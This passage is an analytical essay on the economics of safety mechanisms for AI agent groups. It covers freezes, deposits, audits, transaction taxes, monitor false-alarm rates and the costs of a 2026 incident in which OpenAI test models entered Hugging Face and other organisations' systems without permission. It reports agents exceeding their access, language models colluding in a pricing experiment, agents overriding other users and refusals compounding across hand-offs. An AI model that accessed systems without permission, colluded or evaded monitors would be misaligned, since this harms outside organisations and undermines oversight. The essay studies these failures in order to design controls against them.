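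Few teams have agents that depend on one another this completely, and a good design reduces the dependence. In the September proof, each statement and its proof had a separate file, so that many agents could work without touching the same files. An agent frozen in the middle of one proof would then delay only the agents that needed that result. Agents sometimes divide the work this way themselves. 冷眸 describes groups that avoided conflicts by splitting the work into isolated parts, though they cooperated less as a result. The delay from freezes therefore depends on how the agents share their work as well as on the monitor's false-positive rate, and an operator can reduce it by changing how they share work without making the monitor more accurate.

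### Caution between agents

Other defences change how agents treat messages from one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné et al., 2025) simulated agents working towards a shared goal after an attacker had taken control of one of them. The other agents received general safety instructions or "vaccines", which were invented memories of having handled a malicious message safely. These defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents collaborate less well.

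This loss can build up as work passes from agent to agent. If each agent wrongly refuses 2 percent of the harmless requests it receives, a job with 3 hand-offs has a 94 percent chance of getting through without a refusal, and a job with 20 has a 67 percent chance. A test of one agent would show only the 2 percent. The loss depends on the number of hand-offs, not the number of agents, so a lead agent that deals directly with 999 helpers could lose less work than a chain of 20.

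A restriction can also make a group more productive. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The problems varied by model and environment. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

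In the food-order test, the researchers blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. More of the failed orders succeeded with this block than when they were rerun without it, which is the right comparison because some would succeed on a second attempt by luck. The block works like a very short freeze, and in these cases it produced more finished work.

The result concerns orders that had already failed. In daily use, the rule would also delay orders that were going to succeed, and every agent would use tokens on reading. The rule is probably still worth its cost. If the extra reading cost two cents per order and a failed order cost the group $20, the rule would pay for itself by rescuing one order in 1,000. An operator could check this within days because failed orders, unlike rare disasters, are common enough to count.

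The two experiments are consistent with each other. The defences in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* made agents more suspicious of what others told them, while the block made them take in what others had said before acting. A safety mechanism is more likely to be worth running in normal operation if it also corrects a mistake that agents already make under those conditions.

Even the reading rule would add a lot of work in a large group. If every agent sends one message to all the others, five agents have 20 messages to read in total, and 50 agents have 2,450. A leader could instead read the other 49 agents' messages and send each of them the same summary, which would cut the total to 98, but everyone would then depend on that summary being right. Paliskara and colleagues found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget.

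## Do taxes, freezes and audits change how agents behave?

If agents pay a tax without changing their behaviour, it prevents no harm and the cost of collecting it is wasted. A penalty that deters cheating can prevent a lot of harm at little cost, because the operator rarely has to impose it. The four views differ on which outcome is typical. Taxes and audits barely changed the amount of harm in SWARM, but its agents followed scripts and could not react to a penalty. People and language models can react, so studies of them provide better evidence.

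### When a penalty deters

The standard theory of deterrence comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from breaking it than from doing something else. An agent that cares only about the average outcome is therefore deterred if:

audit probability × detection rate × penalty > gain from the violation

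Suppose a violation gains an agent $1, auditors recognise 80 percent of the violations they check, and the penalty is $25. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the audit probability is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 25), or 5 percent.

A larger penalty allows rarer audits. At the company with 1,000 agents, a reviewer would cost $5,000 a day to check all million daily actions, so checking 5 percent costs $250 a day. If the penalty rises to $250, auditing 0.5 percent deters equally well and costs $25 a day. Becker reached the same conclusion about crime. Catching more offenders takes more police and court time, but a larger fine costs little more to collect. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those heavily.

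Penalties also differ in how much they cost society. Becker pointed out that a fine costs society almost nothing, because somebody else receives what the offender pays, while prison harms the offender and also requires guards and buildings. A forfeited deposit is like a fine. A freeze is closer to prison, because nobody gets the work that the frozen agent would have done. A deposit is therefore the less wasteful deterrent, although a freeze also prevents further violations while it lasts.

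Becker noted a common view that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, offenders who respond this way like taking risks, so it is better to catch more of them and punish each one less. An operator would have to test whether the chance of being caught or the severity of the penalty has more effect on a particular model.

### Where large, rare penalties fail

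Agents own nothing, so the largest penalty an operator can be sure of collecting is the owner's deposit. With a deposit of only $5, the company in the example would have to audit 25 percent of actions. A larger deposit ties up more of the owner's money. The table assumes one deposit for each of the 1,000 agents and 5 percent yearly interest.

| Deposit per agent | Audit rate needed | Cost of audits per day | Interest lost per day | Total per day |
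|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25% | $1,250 | $1 | $1,251 |
| $25 | 5% | $250 | $3 | $253 |
| $210 | 0.6% | $30 | $29 | $59 |
| $2,500 | 0.05% | $3 | $342 | $345 |

The best deposit here is about $210. Beyond that, the owners lose more in interest than the company saves on audits.

A deposit also works badly if the audits come too late. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could commit 100 violations before anyone checks the log. At an audit rate of 5 percent, the auditor would almost certainly find at least one violation, but the agent would have gained $100 and could lose only its $25 deposit. The operator could charge $25 for each violation found, but the deposit would then have to be large enough to cover several charges.

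Owners can also replace suspended agents. If registering a new agent costs $2, a suspension of any length costs the owner little more than that. Without another penalty, the operator would have to audit more than 60 percent of actions. Tomašev and colleagues propose permanent identities for agents, but these solve the problem only if each identity is tied to an owner who can't easily get another identity.

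Audits can also fail by penalizing harmless actions. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse 1 percent of the harmless actions they check. At an audit rate of 5 percent, they make about 500 false accusations a day. With a $25 penalty, these total $12,500, more than the agents' entire computing bill. Raising the penalty to $250 and cutting the audit rate to 0.5 percent reduces false accusations to about 50 a day but leaves the total unchanged. The penalties are transfers, but they could drive honest owners out of the market, and the lost trade would be a deadweight loss.

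Auditing less often does reduce the total cost of correcting these mistakes. If a person paid $60 an hour spends 10 minutes reviewing each accusation, 500 reviews a day cost $5,000 and 50 cost $500.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because an honest agent risks a penalty too. Only the difference between the two risks gives it a reason to comply:

audit probability × (detection rate − false accusation rate) × penalty > gain

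A false accusation rate of 1 percent hardly affects the result. At 30 percent, the audit rate needed with a $25 penalty rises from 5 percent to 8 percent.

### Tax audits in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark that tested whether audits deter tax evasion. The tax authority took a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

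The earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither affected income that someone else, such as an employer, had already reported to the tax authority. Tax evasion on that income was already close to zero.

Random selection makes this strong evidence that audits can deter. It also suggests a cheaper alternative for actions that a second party records. For example, if electricity sellers report every sale to the marketplace, software can compare those reports with what the buying agents claim to have paid. The operator can then reserve audits for actions that nobody else records. The comparison is much less useful if the same agent writes both records or if buyer and seller collude.

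### Transaction taxes in Sweden and France

Transaction taxes have a mixed record. Supporters hope they will reduce volatility, the size of price fluctuations. Barr and Sellin's *Throwing sand in the gears* sets out the argument. Some traders buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, which makes the swings larger, and a tax might discourage them more than it discourages long-term investors. Opponents reply that a tax also discourages traders who steady the market by buying when prices are low. With fewer traders, each sale may move the price further.

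In January 1984, Sweden introduced a tax on share trades that totaled 1 percent of the value of a typical trade. It raised the rate to 2 percent in July 1986. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that share prices and trading fell but volatility did not. After the 1986 increase, much of the trading moved to London.

In 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds and short-term debt, at rates of up to 0.015 percent. Money-market turnover fell 70 percent, from about 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989, which Barr and Sellin attribute largely to the tax. One of their estimates links the tax to lower daily volatility in Treasury bills, but the result is statistically significant only under an assumption that their tests rejected. Sweden abolished the tax on debt in April 1990 and the tax on shares in December 1991.

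The Swedish debt tax illustrates how a very small charge can deter trades. A 0.015 percent tax on a $1 million trade is $150, which is enough to stop the trade if the trader expects to make $100. A tax on agents could likewise be tiny compared with the value of their purchases but large compared with the gain from each extra query.

France introduced a 0.2 percent tax on purchases of shares in large French companies in August 2012. Smaller French companies and foreign companies on the same exchange were exempt, so researchers could use them for comparison. *The impact of the French securities transaction tax on market liquidity* found that the tax reduced trading but had no significant effect on how far a trade moved the price. A Paris School of Economics summary of the research reports that volatility fell by a similar proportion for taxed and untaxed shares in late 2012. Looking only at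 the taxed shares would have made the tax seem responsible for the whole fall.

*Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017) found that shares moved from short-term to long-term investors under France's transaction tax, as supporters of such taxes would hope. But this did not make the market work better, and lower trading volume made it harder to buy and sell. The ECB (2013), the euro area's central bank, found no lasting effect on the gap between buying and selling prices. It thought this was probably because France exempted market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time. Sweden taxed market makers in 1989 and dropped that part of its tax 15 months later.

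Evidence from other countries doesn't show that transaction taxes consistently reduce volatility either. Lindgren (1994), in *Transaction Taxes and Stock Market Volatility*, used 11 years of data from 14 stock markets and found no consistent rise or fall in volatility as tax rates increased. In a model by Adam, Marcet and colleagues (2015), taxes make booms and crashes smaller and shorter but more frequent, and overall volatility rises.

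A transaction tax reduces trading more reliably than it reduces harm. It stops the transactions that are worth least to the people making them, which may not be the most harmful. A one-cent tax deters a harmless query worth half a cent but not a fraudulent one worth ten cents.

A uniform tax works better when the problem is the number of transactions. In the earlier queue example, agents sent 85 tasks a second to a server that could handle 100, and the average task took 67 milliseconds. A tax that reduced the flow by 12 percent, to 75 tasks a second, would cut the average time by 40 percent, to 40 milliseconds. The tax would have to apply wherever the agents can send their tasks, because software can switch to an untaxed service far more easily than Swedish investors could switch to London.

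### China's circuit breaker

A freeze can change how agents behave before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. Falling prices triggered both stages on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days.

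One explanation is that traders rush to sell before a halt, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the index has fallen by 4 percent and a trader needs cash that day. Without a circuit breaker, the trader could wait to see whether prices recover, but the risk that a halt will prevent any sale makes it safer to sell at once. If many traders do the same, their sales cause the halt. When trading resumes after the 5 percent halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so the pressure to sell is even stronger.

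Four days of trading can't prove this explanation, because prices were also falling for other reasons and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the circuit breaker. But the same incentive could exist in a marketplace for agents. If buying agents know that trading will stop after a set number of transactions, they have a reason to buy early as the total approaches the limit. A coding team has less of this problem because its agents share an owner and don't compete to finish before the freeze.

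Hiding the threshold for a freeze, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend, would make it harder for agents to time their rush to act before it. But secret penalties don't deter well, because an agent can't respond to a penalty it doesn't know about. An operator might therefore hide the exact freeze threshold but publish the penalties for cheating.

### Language models that pay taxes

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to income tax. It simulated 100 workers with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and gave each a skill level and a short biography based on US census data. At each step, the workers chose how many hours a week to work. Another agent, the planner, set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the workers.

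After each new set of tax rates, the workers' average utility (a score for how well off they were) changed quickly and settled within about 120 steps as they adjusted. The planner did better when it waited longer before changing the rates.

| Steps between tax changes | Welfare, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

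The runs with fewer steps between changes were also shorter overall, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an operator should wait before judging a new charge. At one action every 86 seconds, the company's agents would take almost three hours to adjust if they needed 120 actions. A switchback experiment that turned the charge on and off every hour would mostly measure how the agents behave while adjusting.

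In a version with the seven US tax brackets, the planner's rates produced 93 percent more welfare than the actual US rates. This figure depends heavily on how Karten and colleagues defined welfare. They gave more weight to low-income workers and subtracted a large penalty whenever a worker was dissatisfied with the tax. Much of the gain could therefore reflect the opinions the model gave its characters.

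The experiment is also weak evidence that taxes change what agents do. Each worker's skill was fixed and the share of workers in each pre-tax income bracket stayed stable, which suggests that working hours changed little overall. The prompts also guided the workers. One example included advice to increase hours because reducing them had made the worker worse off. An agent without such advice might respond more slowly or not at all. The simulation included no harmful behaviour, so it can't show whether a tax would deter it.

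### Enforced fines and written rules

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied deterrence more directly. Two language models each ran a company, and both companies made the same two products. Every round, each model decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models couldn't communicate, but they could collude by leaving one product to each company, so that neither faced much competition.

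The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the companies had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, a program checked public data on output and market shares. A company that appeared to be colluding received a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension. The fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of the company's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Companies that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

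| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect on average, and collusion became worse when GPT-5 Mini ran both companies. The enforced penalties reduced collusion for all three models tested and all three pairings of different models.

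The fines were large enough to deter in theory. With the original game's costs and demand, each company makes about 1,444 a round when both compete and 1,800 when each has a product to itself, a gain of 356. A 35 percent fine on 1,800 is 630, which outweighs the gain if the chance of being fined is above 56 percent. A 100 percent fine outweighs it if the chance is above 20 percent.

The lower profits are not in themselves a loss to society. In the same example, competition lowers the price of each product from 70 to about 63. The two companies together lose 711 a round and their customers gain 889, a net gain of 178. Part of the reported fall in profit may also be fines, which move money without reducing the total. The checking program made no calls to a language model, so it needed very little computing power.

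However, notices may have helped change behaviour even without the fines. Companies facing penalties received one every round, with their current status and advice on how to recover. A fairer test would have included a group that received the notices but was never fined. The penalties also fell far short of deterring every violation. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty.

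The collusion score measures the same things the program penalised: how concentrated each market is and how much each company specialises. Companies could therefore have learned to avoid these patterns without competing. For example, if both made only 30 units of each product, the price would be 70, the same as when each company had its own product, but the score would be zero. In this game, that arrangement would raise their combined profit by only about 4 percent over competition, so they would have little reason to adopt it. It could be more attractive in another market, although the program also checked for companies that moved together, and that check might detect it.

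### An auditor that corrects actions

In *SolarChain-Eval*, Ou, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested an AI auditor in a simulated solar power market. Agents trained by trial and error decided every hour how to distribute rewards and support trading. Some of the reported electricity was invalid, for instance because the panels could not have produced that much. An agent could make the market look busier by supporting trades in this invalid electricity, and Ou and colleagues call this artificial liquidity.

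Some agents trained with a charge for supporting invalid electricity, and others trained without it. Both kinds then ran with and without the auditor, a language model that could replace a risky action with a more cautious one. The table shows the average artificial liquidity in megawatt-hours.

| | No auditor | With auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the charge | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Trained without the charge | 0.201 | 0.190 |

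Without the auditor, the charge was associated with a 0.087 reduction in artificial liquidity. The auditor reduced artificial liquidity by only 0.011 among agents trained without the charge, and did not reduce it among agents trained with the charge. A charge can therefore work well when agents learn from it.

The result provides little evidence about whether audits deter misbehaviour. The agents never encountered the auditor during training and did not learn from its corrections, so they had no chance to adapt to it. The auditor also stepped in before an action took effect and imposed no penalty, so it was closer to a monitor than an auditor.

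The experiment also doesn't show how well an auditor works on a tight budget, because the budget limited only reviews of erratic actions. Signs of serious trouble triggered a review even after the budget had run out. With agents trained under the charge, the auditor reviewed 34 to 37 percent of their hourly decisions, or eight to nine a day, and changed about 96 percent of those it reviewed. This high rate may mean that it selected the right decisions or that it was too cautious. Ou and colleagues plan to find out by including actions they know to be safe.

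### Slowing, rerouting or stopping

Severe collusion became rare in *Institutional AI* even though the penalties were mostly mild. Only 12 of the 742 warnings, fines and suspensions removed a company from the market, and the program blocked another 244 requested suspensions because the suspected collusion had not lasted long enough. A gradual response also gives agents less reason to rush than a single threshold does, because no single step shuts them out completely.

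Microsoft takes a similar approach to runaway spending in TokenOps, a system that gives each agent job a budget. When a job has used about 80 percent of its budget, TokenOps switches it to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer with what it already has. It stops the job only at the limit, because halting legitimate work causes the kind of disruption the control is meant to avoid.

In Microsoft's test of 27 jobs, average spending fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents per job, and the number that finished within the budget rose from 18 to 26. The test compared steering with no control at all, so it can't show how much better steering is than stopping. Finishing within the budget also doesn't mean the answer was right, since a cheaper model might do worse work.

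The test also showed that two agents in separate processes each kept their own count of a shared $2 budget, so together they could have spent $4. Microsoft fixed this with a shared record, but a strict check then requires a network lookup before each model call. Any limit on a group's combined activity, whether it triggers a slowdown or a freeze, also needs a shared count.

The choice between slowing an agent and stopping it depends partly on the number of false alarms. Suppose the company's monitor raises ten false alarms for every real one, and an hour of an agent's work is worth $8. A 30-minute freeze loses $4 of work on each false alarm, while running the agent at half speed loses $2. Stopping is the better choice if:

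extra harm prevented per real alarm > false alarms per real alarm × extra work lost per false alarm

which here means more than 10 × $2, or $20. At half speed, a misbehaving agent would still take about ten actions in 30 minutes, so stopping it is better if each action does more than about $2 of damage. If two other agents have to wait or slow down with it, the threshold rises to about $6. If the monitor raised only one false alarm for every real one, it would fall to about 20 cents without any waiting agents and 60 cents with two.

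Slowing or rerouting an agent makes sense when people can reverse the harm, when alarms are often wrong, or when others depend on the agent's work. Fines make sense when the agent can learn from them and its owner can pay. Stopping the agent makes sense when harm spreads quickly or can't be undone. Even a slowed agent, for example, can delete the only copy of a database in one action. Stopping is also safer when an attacker controls the agent, because fining the owner gives the attacker no reason to stop.

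## What rare failures have cost so far, and who paid

The case for safety mechanisms as protection against rare disasters depends on how much those disasters cost and who pays for them. A developer has much less reason to prevent a loss if others will bear most of it. In the best-documented case so far, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, without permission. They also entered four other services. The total cost is unknown, but OpenAI and outside experts have given figures for parts of it.

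### What the investigations cost

By early August, OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor) investigating the Hugging Face hack. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, depending on which chips OpenAI used, with about $7 million a safe guess. The company had AI agents scan more than 7 billion logs, so $7 million would come to about a tenth of a cent per log.

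Another company would have paid more for the same work, because OpenAI reportedly earns a 70 percent margin on the computing it sells. If that means 70 percent of the price, the bill would have been about $23 million.

The $7 million may not have been extra spending, because OpenAI could have taken the processors from its research budget. If it did, it lost the research it would otherwise have run on them. An OpenAI engineer said in August that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

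OpenAI later began a much larger search for any unintended activity by its agents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that the search covers 50 petabytes of records. At $500,000 a day, the search costs $15 million a month, about twice the likely cost of the July investigation. OpenAI is working backwards through the records month by month and plans to add more computing power, according to the Chinese news report *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (IT之家, 2026).

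OpenAI calculated that if the records were all plain English text, one person reading without a break would need about 66 million years to finish them. Having a language model read everything would also be impractical. On the same assumption, the records contain about 12,500 trillion tokens, which would cost $1.25 billion to read at ten cents per million tokens. That would pay for almost seven years of the review at its current daily cost. OpenAI therefore probably uses cheap filters to choose what its models read, as in a cascade. The review concentrates on records of models visiting or changing websites and on actions that involve passwords and other credentials.

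An outside investigation was much smaller. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days and used about $400,000 worth of AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

The review cost little partly because its scope was narrow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms, and that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of the company's own infrastructure. If the cost scaled with the period covered, reviewing half a year would take about $10 million of model usage.

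### What the pauses cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no amount.

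OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), another Chinese news report, says OpenAI also decided not to restart the training run where the problem occurred. Some of the computing power used on that run may have been wasted.

The direct cost of a pause depends on how much of the equipment the developer can use for something else:

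direct cost = days paused × daily cost of the reserved computing × share left idle

Suppose a developer reserves $10 million of computing a day for training and pauses for two weeks. If 20 percent of the equipment stands idle, the pause costs $28 million. If 5 percent does, it costs $7 million, which is also the likely cost of the July investigation. The developer may also lose revenue because its next model arrives later.

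We can't attribute the August pause only to the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had also found signs that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident specifically (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

Anthropic also had costs. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, the transfer diverts about $205,000 of work a day from Anthropic's products.

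### How this compares with the cost of monitoring

The figures are hard to compare because each one lacks something.

| Cost | Reported figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July investigation | 3 million GPU-hours, worth $4–15 million | Staff time, and whether the spending was extra |
| OpenAI's wider review | Over $500,000 a day | How long it will last |
| METR's investigation | About $400,000 of model usage | The investigators' time |
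| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks | Any sum of money |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Any sum of money |
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% of the computing it covers | How much computing it covers |

The most important missing figure is how much computing OpenAI monitors. Suppose the wider review lasts 180 days and costs $90 million, and a pause costs $28 million. With the $7 million investigation, one serious failure would cost the developer $125 million. If OpenAI monitors $100 million of computing a year, the monitoring costs $20 million and breaks even if it prevents one such failure about every six years. If OpenAI monitors $1 billion a year, the monitoring costs $200 million and has to prevent more than one such failure a year to break even. Neither calculation includes harm to anyone outside the company.

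The existing safeguards might have been enough if OpenAI had used them more widely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying, based on later tests, that its safeguards for released products would have prevented the incident. At the time, OpenAI did not monitor every training or test run with tools, so the only extra expense would have been covering the remaining runs. But OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what had happened, so they probably make prevention look easier than it was.

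A monitor is also useless if nobody acts on its alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. If stopping a test cost $10,000 and missing a real problem cost $7 million, stopping for every alert would be cheaper as long as more than one alert in 700 was real. Staff would find that rule hard to follow after hundreds of false alarms in a row.

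In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones. Faster detection may have helped limit the damage, but the incident could also have been milder from the start. It still led to an 11-day pause at OpenAI.

### What a quiet record proves

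Before July, OpenAI had some reason to think serious failures were very rare. In March 2026 it published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during tests by OpenAI staff.

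A simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with such a record. Suppose every run has the same small probability r of a serious failure, and one run doesn't affect another. The probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of r at which a record that clean would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

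For large n, this gives r ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, for example, the upper bound is 0.3 percent.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures for OpenAI's coding agents is one in 10 million runs. The company carries out 30 million runs every five months, so at that rate it would have three serious failures every five months, or about seven a year. The number of runs cancels out, so after any period without a serious failure, the upper bound for the next period of the same length and activity is about three failures. To show with the same confidence that such failures happen less than once a decade, OpenAI would need 30 years without one.

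The bound also assumes that the monitor detects every failure. If it detects only a share d of them, the upper bound rises to 3 ÷ (n × d).

| Share of failures noticed | Upper bound after 30 million quiet runs | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10 million | 7 |
| 50% | 1 in 5 million | 14 |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | 72 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 720 |

OpenAI had some evidence that its monitor's detection rate, d, was high. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found other incidents too. If employees had reported 20 interactions and the monitor had flagged all 20, the same method would put d at 86 percent or higher with 95 percent confidence. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of problems employees notice, and the monitor may also miss failures that people find hard to see.

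Deliberate tests provide better evidence about hidden failures. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar test at Anthropic in March also found weaknesses. These tests don't measure d, but they make it unsafe to assume it is 100 percent.

The runs are also less independent than the rule requires. If agents carry out the same routine task 1,000 times with the same model, the runs will probably all succeed or all fail in the same way. Then 30 million runs may provide no more information than 30,000 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to one failure in 10,000 kinds of task.

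A good safety record also applies only to the kind of work it covers. OpenAI's record came from coding agents that its employees used, while the July incident happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's review of such tests found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. That rate, from a far smaller sample, is over 200 times the upper bound for OpenAI's coding agents. The two companies use different models and may count incidents differently, but a gap this large suggests that the type of task matters a great deal.

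OpenAI reserved the highest severity level for rare and serious forms of misalignment, such as a model that consistently schemes against its developers. A model that is too eager to finish its task could do as much damage without reaching that level.

The March record is a better guide to the ordinary cost of monitoring. The monitor raised a thousand moderate alerts in 30 million runs, or 0.003 percent. If each alert took two hours to review at $150 an hour, five months of reviews would cost $300,000, far less than the $7 million investigation. People who expect safety to become cheap can fairly cite this estimate, but it leaves out milder alerts and the cost of computing power for the monitor.

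### Harm to other organisations

The sums so far are mostly what developers spent on their own systems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) indicates that the problem may have affected more than 100 other organisations. An organisation that receives such an alert has to find out what the agents did, and may have to change passwords or inform its own customers. If each of 100 organisations spent $50,000 on this, the total would be $5 million, close to the likely cost of OpenAI's July investigation.

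Some of those affected had no dealings with OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed non-public data about bushfires on a New South Wales government website in June. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and then informed the state government. The website was the sixth Australian government site the company had notified since the start of September. Fortune describes a German wiki whose moderators had to delete pages AI agents had written, and the time they spent doesn't appear in any developer's accounts.

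Economists would expect a developer to spend too little on safety when other people bear some of the losses, because its break-even calculation leaves those losses out. If the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, a monitor has to prevent harm worth more than five times its cost before the developer has a financial reason to buy it.

OpenAI also benefited from METR's investigation without paying for it. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, partly to investigate AI incidents, so its funders pay some of the cost of finding out what went wrong at AI companies. This makes METR less dependent on the companies it investigates, but it also means developers don't pay the full cost of their failures.

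### Who pays for the monitoring

OpenAI isn't billing customers for the new monitoring because, according to The Next Web, the cost reflects internal research. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030, so its investors are paying for now.

That statement may not cover the monitoring of customers' own agents. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it now monitors all tool use in the released model, "with significant compute cost." The company could absorb this cost too, raise its prices, or allow customers less use for the same price.

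Customers can also lose money when a safety restriction blocks legitimate work. Axios reports that OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work on security flaws. If a hospital has to pay a consultant $5,000 for a check that Astra could have done for $50, the restriction costs the hospital $4,950. OpenAI's 20 percent figure doesn't include such losses.

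### Rivals that do not slow down

Competition can make a developer even less willing to spend. Suppose a pause costs a developer $30 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, $40 million of it to the developer and $60 million to other people. A developer that pauses alone also loses $50 million of business to its rival. The table shows what one developer gains or loses in each case, compared with neither pausing.

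| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | +$10 million | −$40 million |
| Developer carries on | +$50 million | $0 |

The developer is $40 million better off if it carries on, whatever its rival does. But if both carry on, both do worse than if they had both paused, and other people suffer $120 million of harm that the developers could have prevented.

If the developer had to compensate other people for their $60 million loss, pausing would be $20 million better for it than carrying on, whether or not the rival paused. An enforceable agreement between the developers would also work. The AI companies' public letter *Pacing the Frontier* urged governments to help build tools for slowing down automated AI development.

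For a short time in August 2026, OpenAI had paused training and Anthropic, the other leading American developer, had not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because it believed its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. Anthropic had set out its case in a 186-page risk report. Its confidence may have been justified, but customers couldn't easily check. A rival that keeps training also puts pressure on a company that has stopped.

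OpenAI nevertheless paused first, which the simple model doesn't predict, and Anthropic changed course soon afterwards. By late September, both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Competitive pressure therefore did not stop either company from slowing down, but it may have made the pauses shorter, and neither company stopped developing new models.

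### Liability, customers and reputation

People who trust market incentives have a good explanation for OpenAI's decision, which is that a serious failure can cost a developer far more than the investigation. OpenAI is preparing to go public, and Forlini expects its handling of the incident to affect the initial share price. For a company worth $500 billion, a 1 percent fall would cost the owners $5 billion, about 700 times the likely cost of the July investigation. A developer under such pressure may spend more than the direct harm would justify.

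Legal pressure also followed less than a month after the breach became public, in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August. Hacking another company is a serious crime when a person does it, but Forlini notes that the law is unclear on whether an agent's actions count as its developer's own. Until courts decide, developers can't know how much of the harm they will have to pay for.

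Even with a clear rule, harm spread thinly across many organisations could go uncompensated. Suppose 100 organisations each lose $20,000, and suing would cost each of them $50,000. None of them will sue separately, so the developer pays nothing for $2 million of harm. A joint lawsuit could solve this, provided the organisations know about one another.

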